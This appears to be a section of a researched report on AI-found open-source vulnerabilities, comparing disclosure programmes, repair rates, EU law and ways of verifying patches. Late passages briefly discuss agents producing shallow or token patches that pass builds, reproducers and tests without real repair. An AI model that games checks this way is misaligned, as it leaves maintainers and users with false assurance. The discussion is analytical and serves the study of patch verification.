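Anthropic first published its figures in May, and Coopersmith (2026) shared them with the oss-security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. As of 22 May, the company had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to 281 projects and knew of patches for 97. By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 to 680 projects and knew of patches for 629. The share with a known patch doubled from 6% to 12%.

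Anthropic said in May that the figure was low partly because the 90-day deadline had not yet passed, and that it had probably missed some fixes. It also said that several maintainers were severely short of time, and that some had asked it to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* covered the same update under the heading "Patching becomes the bottleneck".

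Timing explains less of the November figure. Even if all 629 known patches had been for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those first 1,596 would still have been open more than five months later. The true number of neglected flaws could be lower, because Anthropic doesn't hear about every fix and some reports were mistaken or described flaws that a project had decided to leave alone.

Some reports were also repeats. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three of the totals fell between October and November, partly because many reported findings turned out to duplicate the company's other findings. A maintainer who received both had to work out that they were the same flaw.

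Maintainers had responded to 3,635 of the reports, or 71%. So they had seen most of the unpatched flaws, which were waiting for a decision or a repair. A good patch might have helped with the repair, but this can't be confirmed because Anthropic doesn't publish which reports came with a candidate patch or whether the maintainers used it.

### Thirty days to fix a serious flaw

On 16 November Anthropic shortened its disclosure deadlines. For reports sent from 1 January 2027, it plans to publish high- and critical-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, instead of the previous 90 days for all flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) argues that the old deadline assumed that flaws would be repaired at human speed and that anyone else was unlikely to find the same flaw. Models can now help write fixes, and the company is seeing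 more cases where more than one party finds the same flaw.

Maintainers who are making progress can ask for another 14 days. Anthropic will agree a separate timetable for flaws that nobody can fix quickly, such as those that require a change to an internet standard. If a maintainer doesn't answer within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator. None of these terms apply to findings that no human has reviewed. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, notes that Anthropic did not say which deadline those findings have.

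Two earlier cases suggest how tight a 30-day deadline is. The curl team confirmed its worst flaw of 2026 within hours and released the fix 29 days after the report, so a well-organised project would have met the new deadline with one day to spare. The PHP team took 28 days to respond to the flaws that Wiz reported and another 30 to release fixes, so it would have missed the deadline even with the extension.

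Anthropic is also holding reports of serious flaws that were not fixed by the old deadline, which Zorz points out was three times as long as the new one. The company is giving the software's maintainers 30 more days before it publishes.

If AI-written fixes are a reason to shorten the deadline, Anthropic is well placed to write them because it has some of the strongest models. It promises "a patch or mitigation where possible" with each report, and it offers eligible maintainers six months of free access to Claude, which they could use to write their own. A volunteer who gets 30 days and no patch could still reasonably object that Anthropic is relying on AI to make repairs faster but hasn't provided a fix.

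A candidate patch is probably most useful when maintainers don't respond to the report. By November, maintainers had not responded to 1,452 of Anthropic's reports. If the company eventually publishes a flaw in an abandoned project, a Linux distribution could examine the candidate patch and apply it to its own copy of the software. Without one, the distribution would have to write a fix from the published description while attackers were reading it too.

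### Patch the Planet's pull requests

OpenAI's partners put more emphasis on repair. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes the programme's first results under the heading "We brought patches, not just bug reports". The firm's engineers submit findings to each project in the way it prefers. If a finding can be made public, they open an issue (a written report on the project's site) or a pull request (a proposed code change that the maintainers can review and merge).

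Sensitive findings go through private channels, such as HackerOne's reporting service, GitHub's security advisories, mailing lists and private forks. A private fork is a closed copy of the code where the finder and the maintainers can work on a patch together. Private channels let finders send a patch without showing attackers the flaw, but they also keep much of the work out of the public record.

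The public record of the first week lists 64 pull requests, of which maintainers had merged 37 by 22 June. Trail of Bits (2026) notes that the maintainers of aiohttp, a Python library for web connections, wrote eight of the merged changes themselves after receiving private reports. A maintainer also wrote one of the merged changes to go-jose, a library for signing and encrypting data. At least nine of the 37 merged fixes were therefore not the finder's patch, which makes the merge count weaker evidence that maintainers want patches from finders.

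Some of the others were not vulnerability fixes either. At python.org, the engineers added an automated check for mistakes in the project's build scripts and fixed those it found. In RustCrypto, a collection of encryption libraries, they proposed new features alongside corrections. These contributions are useful and fit the programme's aim of improving projects in general, but they make the number of merged pull requests a poor measure of how well AI repairs vulnerabilities.

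The maintainers of the Go programming language asked for issues without patches. Trail of Bits opened 18 issues, and all were still open at the end of the first week. Andrew Morton had a similar preference for the Linux kernel in January. A general duty to send patches would need an exception for projects that don't want them, though the finder could still write a patch privately to check its diagnosis.

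By August 2026, Trail of Bits and its partners had reported 2,036 potential bugs in 70 codebases. Maintainers had merged fixes for 466 of them, and fixes for another 213 were open for review. The programme's dashboard lists the other 1,357, or two thirds, as "reported + confirmed", though some of these may have had a private patch. The public list also includes nine findings in the network monitor Zeek without a pull request.

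The total of 2,036 includes every report, even those that maintainers closed during triage, so some of the 1,357 may not have needed a fix. The total may also include duplicates, because two entries for Scapy, a tool for building and reading network messages, have titles that differ by one word. The quality of the merged patches is disputed because Off-by-1 Labs criticised some of the programme's patches in the study that Trail of Bits later reviewed.

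### From thousands of findings to 99 reports

The MDASH pilot was much smaller and spent more human time on each project. Wolf and Cochran, who announced it for GitHub on 17 November, say it turned thousands of raw findings into 99 private reports. 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes the steps. A Microsoft model, MAI Cyber, scanned the code. GitHub's security team then removed duplicate findings. Seven researchers at Microsoft's FORGE Lab confirmed by hand which of the remaining findings were real flaws and worked out a specific solution before anyone wrote to the maintainers.

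The six projects were AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. All had received money from GitHub's fund for open-source security, and the software connected with them gets more than 20 billion downloads a month.

According to 商傳媒, maintainers received validated reports with repair suggestions. Those suggestions could be anything from a paragraph of advice to finished code, so the pilot is weaker evidence for compulsory patches than the title of GitHub's announcement implies. It shows that maintainers can act on a careful report with a proposed solution, whether or not that solution is a patch.

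The researchers spent about two days per project on manual checks. If one person checked each project, the six projects took 12 person-days, or about an hour per report. If all seven people worked on every project, the total was 84 person-days, or nearly seven hours per report.

An ImageMagick maintainer said that understanding a security report used to take 30 minutes to an hour before any repair could start, and that the validated reports made this much more efficient. Removing that step from all 99 reports would save the maintainers between 50 and 99 hours. The filtering probably saved them far more, because if Microsoft had sent 2,000 raw findings, reading them at half an hour each would have taken 1,000 hours.

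By 15 November the maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. A Netty maintainer said that the bottleneck was now repairing vulnerabilities rather than finding them, and that repair depended on the maintainers' limited time. That fits Kubernetes' experience better than curl's, but seven researchers had already checked the reports this maintainer was describing, so repair naturally made up more of the remaining work.

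Microsoft used the same system on the Linux kernel. Zhang (2026), in *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports*, counts 38 merged fixes and 33 CVE entries from 59 reports. The researchers also built eight working demonstrations that an ordinary user could take full control of a machine, which would have left maintainers little doubt that those flaws mattered.

### Why the repair rates are hard to compare

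| Programme | Date in 2026 | Reports | Known fixes | Fixes per 100 reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glasswing | 22 May | 1,596 | 97 | 6 |
| Glasswing | 2 November | 5,087 | 629 | 12 |
| Patch the Planet | August | 2,036 | 466 | 23 |
| MDASH, six projects | 15 November | 99 | 55 | 56 |
| MDASH, Linux kernel | 11 November | 59 | 38 | 64 |

The programmes offer different amounts of help with the repair. Anthropic sends a patch only when it has one, Patch the Planet makes patches its main selling point, and MDASH proposed a solution for each flaw. They also differ in so many other ways that the table can't show whether more help leads to more fixes.

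The three projects counted different things. The MDASH researchers had confirmed every flaw in their 99 reports. Patch the Planet's 2,036 were potential bugs, including reports that maintainers closed during triage. Glasswing's total includes thousands of reports that no outside firm had checked.

When a programme is growing fast, its repair rate also understates how many of its reports will eventually be fixed. Suppose a company sends 100 reports on the first of every month from January, and maintainers fix each one after three months. By the middle of April the company has sent 400 reports and maintainers have fixed 100, so the repair rate is 25%, even though maintainers will eventually fix them all. Glasswing more than tripled its reports between May and November, so many of them were fairly new when Anthropic counted the fixes.

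Severity also affects whether a flaw gets patched. By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- and critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported, or 14%, compared with 6% of all its reports. Maintainers sensibly repair the worst flaws first, but those flaws may also have had more careful reports. Even within one programme, then, the difference may reflect both severity and report quality.

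The choice of projects may matter most. Microsoft and GitHub worked with six projects that GitHub already funded, while Anthropic reported to 680, some of which are bound to be unmaintained. The number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference on its own, because Glasswing averaged only seven or eight per project, MDASH about 16 and Patch the Planet 29. However, a few projects could have received far more than the average.

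No company controls how many reports a project receives in total. Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with maintainers before it sends a large batch. But ImageMagick has received reports from Google's Big Sleep, Anthropic and the MDASH pilot, and a pace that suits its maintainers for one company's reports may be too fast if all three send them at that pace.

### A comparison that would isolate the patch

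To find out what the patch contributes, someone would have to compare reports that differ only in whether they include one. One of these programmes could take several hundred confirmed flaws, write and test a patch for each, and group the flaws by project and severity. Every report would include a description and a reproducer, but only a randomly chosen half of each group would also include the patch.

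The researchers should record when the maintainers merged and released each fix, how many hours they spent on it, and whether they used the supplied patch or wrote their own. The researchers should also count later corrections to each fix for at least a year, because incomplete fixes typically stay incomplete for about half a year.

Withholding a finished patch might seem unfair to the projects and their users, so the company could instead send it two weeks after the report. This would also test the proposal to report first and send the patch later. If attackers began to exploit the flaw, the company should send the patch immediately.

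The experiment would need more reports than MDASH sent. If 50% of the flaws reported without a patch and 65% of those reported with one were fixed within 30 days, about 170 reports in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That assumes the reports are independent, which they aren't when the same two people handle ten of them. Maintainers might also deal with the patched reports first, which would exaggerate the benefit of a patch. Assigning whole projects to one group or the other would avoid this but require many more projects (Glasswing has 680).

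Anthropic could learn something sooner by comparing its existing reports that included candidate patches with those that didn't. The comparison would probably overstate how much the patches help, because a model is more likely to produce a patch when the flaw is simple, and maintainers fix simple flaws faster anyway.

### From a merged fix to a protected user

Maintainers fixed 55 flaws in the MDASH pilot, but 41 of the fixes were not yet in a released version on 15 November. People who used the released version were as exposed to those 41 flaws as before. If the corrected code was public, they were arguably worse off, since attackers could study the change.

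The other programmes' figures don't separate the two stages as clearly. Patch the Planet counts fixes that projects have merged. Anthropic defines "patched upstream" on one page as a fix that maintainers have created and released, and on another as a patch that has "landed", which usually means merged. If it counts merged patches, some of the 629 may not have been released. Anthropic warns that even a released patch may not be widely installed.

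Many projects support several versions at once, and a fix for the newest may not work in the others. Somebody then has to backport the fix, which means adapting it to the older code. If nobody does, the project can truthfully report the flaw as fixed while everyone on an older version still has it. An agent that has written a patch and still has the reproducer could try to adapt the patch to each supported version and test it there. Maintainers often find this work tedious, so requiring agents to attempt backports might help them more than requiring a patch for only the newest version.

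Linux distributions add their own delay. Canonical, which makes Ubuntu, has a two-week update cycle, so a fix that just misses one update may wait another two weeks. Suppose maintainers merge a fix in public on day 10 and release it on day 28. Ubuntu might then not deliver it until day 42. Attackers would have had 32 days to study the change before Ubuntu users could install it, and a patch from the finder would have shortened only the first ten days.

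Under its new policy, Anthropic would normally publish the full technical details 30 days after the patch became available, instead of 45. In this example that is day 58, which leaves Ubuntu users 16 days to install the update. Many will get it automatically. Updating is harder when the code is built into another product. For example, Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that could have let an attacker forge the certificate that identifies a bank's website. The library's developers had patched it by May, but each device maker then had to adopt the new version and get it to its customers.

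### Open source as a testing ground

The Atlantic Council, a US think tank, has criticised AI labs for using open source as a testing ground. The labs gain from these programmes because they can try their models on real software and advertise the number of flaws found. Microsoft announced a new model, MAI Cyber 2, alongside the results of the MDASH pilot. The open-source projects get safer code, but also work they did not ask for.

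Anthropic's policy requires authorisation to look for flaws in closed-source software but lets the company scan open-source software without asking. Scanning without asking is legal and in users' interest, but it means that a volunteer project, unlike a software company, usually can't decide when it is ready for a thousand findings.

The criticism applies less to a programme that also does or funds the work it causes. Microsoft's researchers spent days on each project before they contacted anyone, and Trail of Bits assigned engineers to write fixes. Anthropic pays six firms to check findings and offers maintainers free scans and model access, but it sent most of its reports without the firms' check. Requiring a patch wouldn't by itself answer the objection. If a lab sends 50 unchecked findings with 50 unchecked patches, the maintainers have twice as much to read, and they end up testing the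 model's ability to write patches as well as its ability to find flaws.

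## Who could require a patch attempt, and how it could be checked

Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each chose how much repair work to send with their reports, and each could later change that choice. A law could require them to attempt a patch. The closest existing law is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which will require many companies to share a fix they have already written, but won't require anyone to attempt one before reporting a flaw.

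### What EU law will require from December 2027

The Act, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), covers "products with digital elements", which means most software and connected devices that companies sell in the EU. Article 13(6) concerns the components of these products, including open-source code. According to *CHAPTER II*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the articles, a manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component must report it to whoever makes or maintains the component and remedy it. If the manufacturer has "developed a software or hardware modification" to remedy the vulnerability, it must also share the relevant code or documentation with the component's maker or maintainer.

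Suppose the company that built Daybook into its product for schools discovers that the weekly e-mail prints private titles. It has to tell Daybook's two volunteers and protect the schools. If it rewrites the shared routine, it must also send the volunteers its new code, but it has nothing to share if it waits for their fix or replaces Daybook with another calendar. The article doesn't apply to the researcher who first found the flaw, because she sells no product.

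Sorena's *FAQ EU Cyber Resilience Act*, a compliance guide that draws on the European Commission's published answers, gives the same interpretation of the article, that manufacturers have to share code only if they have developed a fix. The article does give companies a reason to develop one, since they must protect their own customers somehow and a patch will often be the easiest way. But it doesn't require them to finish the patch before they send the report.

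The duty starts on 11 December 2027, according to *CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to notify the authorities of vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in their products, even if the flaw comes from somebody else's component. A company that breaches Article 13 risks a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Volunteers who give their software away outside any commercial activity have no duties under the Act, so it can't oblige Daybook's maintainers to read or accept the school company's patch.

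An AI company that scans code it does not sell is not the manufacturer of the products containing that code, so Article 13(6) does not cover most of what a programme like Glasswing does. The same company might still be a manufacturer of other products. If it sells a desktop application that includes curl and its agent finds a flaw in curl, it will have to report the flaw, protect its own users and share any patch it writes.

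Sorena's *Vulnerability handling and disclosure* explains that draft guidance from March 2026 narrows this duty further. It covers only the version of the component that the manufacturer integrated, and only flaws in the component itself, not in how the manufacturer combined it with other code. Even if the Act had applied in 2025, Google would have had no duty to FFmpeg over the Smush flaw unless one of its own products contained the flawed version of the decoder.

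It is also unclear when a company that uses agents has "identified" a vulnerability. Addleshaw Goddard advises manufacturers to settle who decides that they have become aware of an exploited flaw, and agents raise the same question for other flaws. By November, people had reviewed only about a sixth of the candidates that Anthropic's models had produced. If unreviewed candidates counted as identified, a manufacturer with a similar backlog would have to forward thousands of them to volunteers. Otherwise, it could postpone its duty by leaving them unreviewed.

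The Act may also increase the number of reports, because every manufacturer that scans its components will have to report the flaws it finds. OpenSSF expects some manufacturers to respond by forking, which means keeping their own repaired copy of a project. A manufacturer facing steep fines and tight deadlines can't wait for a volunteer who has no time to review its patch. Its customers then get the fix, but the manufacturer has to maintain its copy alone, and other users may no longer know which version to install.

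### Rules that projects, platforms and companies set themselves

Outside the law, people can only attach conditions to things they control, such as their own time, a website, prize money or access to a model. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) sets out how the company reports flaws in other people's software, and SecurityWeek describes the terms of one of the company's bounties. These and other published rules differ in whether they ask for a patch and in what happens without one:

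| Rule or terms | Asks for a patch? | If no patch comes |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel's instructions for AI assistants | Yes | The text implies that a report can still go ahead in very rare cases |
| OpenSSF's guide for finders | Yes, "wherever possible" | No penalty, unless the project sets one |
| CNCF's guidance | Yes, with a test that it works | No stated penalty, though finders who can't follow the guidance should not report |
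| GitHub's private reporting | No | The report goes through, up to a daily limit |
| OpenAI's bounty for misuse of its agents | No, but it asks for recommended steps or mitigations | OpenAI decides the reward |
| Anthropic's reports to maintainers | Anthropic sends one if it has one | Anthropic reports the flaw anyway |
| OpenAI's reports to maintainers | No | OpenAI reports the flaw anyway |

CNCF's position is less clear than the others. It sets no penalty for reports without a patch, but its instructions, which call for a tested fix, end with the sentence "If you can't follow these principles, don't file reports." Taken literally, this would stop a finder from reporting a serious, proven flaw that no model could repair. CNCF probably had careless bulk reporters in mind. It also says that whoever owns the code owns the fix, so it treats the finder's patch as an example, not the repair itself.

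OpenSSF suggests that maintainers "consider requiring a proposed patch". Its advice to finders is less demanding, and says that fixes are more important than findings. It argues partly from fairness. Finders have "the privilege to use these tools", while most maintainers lack access to them, so finders should also use them to help with the repair. The guide estimates that a developer needs one to eight hours to review a report and says a draft patch can save hours of work, but it offers no measurements for either claim.

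Some projects refuse AI-written code, and the guide also tells finders to respect that. A finder whose only patch came from an agent should then send those projects the report without a patch.

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for the Go programming language, draws a very different conclusion from the same tools. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) recalls telling new team members that they could ignore any outside contribution except a vulnerability report. Maintainers owed the sender a prompt answer for bringing them a rare insight and keeping it secret. He thinks neither reason still holds, because anyone, including maintainers and attackers, can now get the same findings from a language model.

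Valsorda thinks the bottleneck is working out which findings are real, and that outsiders can't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them. If he is right, a stranger's patch doesn't help much either, because the maintainers could ask their own model for one. OpenSSF's argument holds only where the finder has better tools than the maintainer. That was often true in May, when OpenSSF published its guide, and it is still true when the finder has a model that its maker restricts to a few users. It is less true when the maintainer is someone like Nick Craig-Wood at rclone, who already uses AI to judge reports and write fixes.

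A project can also change its intake rules so that more people can write the patch. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urges other projects to copy curl's decision to handle low- and medium-severity flaws in public, like ordinary bugs. Anyone who reads the report can then send a fix, and the finder takes on no new duty. A patch requirement would make the finder attempt the fix even when someone else is better suited to it.

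### What GitHub, bounties and model access can influence

GitHub could influence more finders than any single project can. Wolf and Cochran say in the title of their GitHub announcement that maintainers need fixes, but GitHub doesn't ask finders for them in its reporting channel. The daily limits it introduced in October count each account's new reports equally, whether or not they include a well-tested patch. Vaughan-Nichols writes that the limits address volume rather than validity.

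Project administrators can set their own daily limit and exempt people they trust. They could use this to favour finders whose earlier patches were good, though they don't have to. Finders who have reached the limit can still comment on reports they have already filed, so the limit doesn't prevent them from reporting a flaw first and sending a patch later.

A private report on GitHub reaches only a few people. *Handling Your First GHSA*, a guide for maintainers from the Linux Foundation project Alpha-Omega, explains that the report goes to whoever administers the repository and leaves no public trace. In November, GitHub gave organisations roles that let somebody work on private reports, and open a private fork to write the fix in, without becoming an administrator (*Security advisory permissions are now generally available*, 2026). A project with willing helpers might gain as much from these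 roles as from a rule that makes finders send patches.

Whoever funds a bounty can encourage patches by choosing what to pay for. The OpenAI bounty, which covers ways of misusing products such as the Atlas browser, offers up to $7,500 for a serious problem that the finder can reproduce consistently, if the report includes "a clear set of recommended steps or mitigations". Outsiders usually can't see a commercial product's code, so such a bounty can't ask for much more than advice. An open-source project could ask for a patch, but the projects that most need patches have little money for rewards.

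GitHub restructured its bug bounty program in July 2026. *Next chapter* (Cassell, 2026) presents the change as an improvement for researchers. *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* (Hale, 2026) says the company now runs one public program and one private one. This suggests GitHub dealt with the AI-generated reports by sorting reporters rather than requiring more in each report. DARPA's contest got teams to write patches by paying for them, but DARPA also paid for the thorough testing that determined which patches earned the money.

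Companies that restrict access to their strongest models could also require users to attempt a patch for the flaws they find. CNCF wrote in April that some models were "under very limited access rules" and that the companies would turn some projects away, but it mentions no obligation to repair anything after getting access. Such a condition would apply even to operators who have never read a project's rules. It wouldn't apply to anyone using an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves.

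### OpenAI's policy for its own reports

OpenAI announced its policy in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (June 2025). The September version covers flaws that OpenAI's agents, researchers and other staff find in third-party software. A typical report explains the impact, lists the affected versions, and includes steps to reproduce the flaw or a proof of concept where possible. OpenAI may add a ready-made environment that reproduces the flaw. The list doesn't include a patch. In Patch the Planet, the company supports much more than it promises in the policy.

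The policy is stricter about checking. It requires a security engineer to review every report from an automated system before OpenAI sends it, and a second engineer to review every report from the first. Anthropic, by contrast, had sent most of its reports without having its outside firms check them. For a project like curl, where judging reports takes most of the time, OpenAI's review could help more than a patch.

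OpenAI also sets no fixed date for publication and usually waits for the maintainers' consent. This removes some of the pressure that FFmpeg's volunteers complained about. But the company may publish without consent if the maintainers have not acted "with appropriate diligence", and it doesn't say how it judges this. A volunteer who takes six months to write a difficult fix might look negligent to OpenAI. OpenAI also states that the policy creates no contract and that it may deviate from it, so neither maintainers nor users could hold the company to these promises.

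### Training models to repair flaws

An AI company could build the requirement into its model by training the model to write a fix whenever it finds a flaw. Published accounts cover the software built around models in much more detail than training models to repair code. Google's description of CodeMender is mostly about debuggers, fuzzing and checking tools. In an account of flaws Claude had found, Anthropic wrote that it was "accelerating our efforts to automate patch development" so that it could reliably fix bugs as it finds them, but it didn't explain whether that meant training, better tools or both.

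Its reporting process at that stage was meant mainly to reduce false positives, so that maintainers would not waste time on them. That priority is reasonable if Stenberg is right about how maintainers spend their time.

Le and colleagues warned that training on the usual automatic checks would reward shallow patches. Enforcing a patch requirement with the same checks would have the same weakness, because operators would have a reason to do whatever passes.

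### What a maintainer can and cannot verify

A maintainer can confirm, without trusting the sender, that a patch exists, builds, stops the reproducer and passes the regression suite. The reproducer check is only as good as the reproducer, which has to use the program as a user or an attacker would. CNCF's contributors have seen some reproducers that didn't compile, and others that copied code out of the project and attacked the copy. Suppose an agent copies Daybook's appointment routine into a separate file and shows that the copy returns private titles. It has not shown that Daybook reveals them, because the real program might remove the titles at a later step. The maintainers would learn nothing about either version of Daybook by running that file before and after a patch.

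OpenSSF also asks finders to supply test cases, which the project can add to its suite to stop the flaw from coming back. These could partly make up for the test the developer hasn't written yet. But if the same agent writes the patch and the test, any misunderstanding will be in both. An agent that thinks nobody should see the title of a private appointment would hide it even from the owner, then write a test confirming that the owner can't see it. A maintainer who reads the test could still spot the mistake, as in the PHP case.

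No check of the patch can show how hard the operator tried. An operator who wants to satisfy the rule with as little work as possible could send a token patch that leaves every appointment out of Daybook's weekly e-mail. The program would still build, the reproducer would no longer trigger the flaw, and the test suite would pass if nobody had written a test for that e-mail. The operator could also let the agent try once and declare that it had failed. A log of the agent's session would be some evidence of effort, but the operator chooses which session to send, and a log may be long only because the agent kept repeating itself.

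Model fees hardly justify making an attempt just to satisfy the requirement. At the average prices Off-by-1 Labs paid, one attempt for each of the 5,087 flaws that Anthropic had reported by November would have cost between $10,700 and $14,300 in total. An operator saves far more by not having a person read the results, and the maintainer can't tell from a patch whether anyone has read it.

A regulator could find out more than a maintainer can. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, national authorities can demand a manufacturer's internal documents about how it handles vulnerabilities (*The Cyber Resilience Act*, cyberresilienceact.eu). A law that required patch attempts could give authorities the same power over companies that run agents. The authorities would then have to decide how much effort was enough for each flaw, which would take experts who are already in short supply. They would also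 have little power over an anonymous individual running an agent.

The rule is even easier to evade if it applies only to flaws that AI found. OpenSSF warns that any contributor may use AI for any part of their work, and that nobody can be certain of recognising it. Operators could therefore avoid the requirement by not disclosing that they used an agent. The kernel's developers gave up on their tag for AI-assisted patches even though using it carried no such requirement, so they could expect even less honest labelling if disclosing AI use meant having to attempt a patch.

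Large companies are less likely to hide their tools because they want credit for what they find. OpenAI's policy, for instance, asks projects to credit discoveries to "OpenAI Security Research - Aardvark". Operators who hide their tools are more likely to be individuals, and they probably send many of the reports that maintainers find hardest to deal with.

A project that demanded a patch from everyone would avoid the problem, but it would lose accurate reports from people who can't program. For example, someone who works at one of Daybook's customers might see a colleague's medical appointment in the weekly e-mail and not know how to write a fix. This person could ask an AI model for a patch but would be unable to judge it, so the maintainers would receive the kind of unreviewed patch they are trying to avoid.

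### Machine-checked proofs

Running a reproducer tests a patch on one input, and fuzzing tests it on millions, but an attacker may find an input that neither has tried. A formal proof can show that the program meets a specification, a precise statement of what it must do or must never do, for every permitted input. A small, heavily examined proof checker verifies each step. Writing such proofs used to take experts years.

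In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem showed that a language model could do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries that were already in OSS-Fuzz, the Google service that fuzzes FFmpeg. Each library in OSS-Fuzz has short test programs, each of which feeds arbitrary data into one part of the library.

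The researchers converted these test programs into specifications. A typical one requires that, for any input under 64 MB, the program finish without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own internal checks. Claude then wrote a proof, which the core of the Rocq proof checker accepted or rejected. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs, and Anthropic said the work took a few weeks.

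A library with a bug that violates its specification can't be proved correct, so Claude had to fix the library before it could finish the proof. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including a vulnerability in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs ran to about 180 million lines, but nobody has to read them because a program checks them.

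This is a much stronger test of a patch than the kernel's procedure requires. *P2Patch* often found a second way to trigger a flaw it had just patched. A no-crash proof for the patched program rules out any second way to trigger the flaw through that test program, at least for inputs under 64 MB. An agent also can't persuade the checker with a confident explanation, as it might persuade a tired maintainer or another language model. For the same reason, a proof would be a better signal for training than a reproducer that stops working.

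But a program can avoid crashing and still be wrong. The AI-written patch for PHP's range() function turned a crash into an error message, which a no-crash specification allows. The two safety checks that broke FFmpeg's game videos would also pass, since refusing to show a picture is not a crash. Daybook's flaw doesn't involve a crash even before the repair. These proofs therefore rule out patches that leave another route to the same crash, but not patches that remove something users need.

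A fuller specification can deal with both. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression library, follows the published standard for its format. A patch that rejected valid compressed files would presumably fail that test. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) describes how Google's agents proved properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol, including forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals today's keys can't read yesterday's messages.

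Signal's designers had published exactly what the protocol should guarantee, and the zlib format has had a written standard since the 1990s, but most projects have nothing comparable. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is deciding what to prove and which assumptions to make. They work for a company that sells formal verification, but the Signal project supports their view. Its 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, and a human guided the agent that wrote the specifications. If one of those lines describes the wrong behaviour, the checker will accept a proof that the code behaves that way.

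The proof also covers only the system it describes. Anthropic's proofs are about programs compiled for RISC-V, a processor type few servers use, and running one task at a time on a simplified model of Linux. A compiler could in principle introduce a fault when translating the same library for another processor. The security company Zellic is working on proofs for the x86 processors used in most PCs and servers, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents what the company believes is the first published proof that covers a whole x86 Linux program from start to finish.

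Anything outside the model can still fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes fuzzing a version of zlib that somebody had proved correct with Lean, another proof checker. The fuzzing exposed a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory. The error was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code every Lean program needs to run, which the proof did not cover. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the method but complains that people mean many different things by "formally verified". A maintainer who receives a patch with a proof would need to know which inputs, processor and guarantees the proof covers.

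For now, a proof is most practical where a project already has fuzz tests and the flaw is a memory error or a crash. Even in those cases, Claude could not prove some specifications, and Anthropic is publishing a list of them. For Daybook, an agent would first need a precise rule about who may see what, covering owners, colleagues, assistants who manage someone else's calendar, and appointments that change from private to public. Only the two volunteers can say what that rule should be, and they would need a free evening to write it down.
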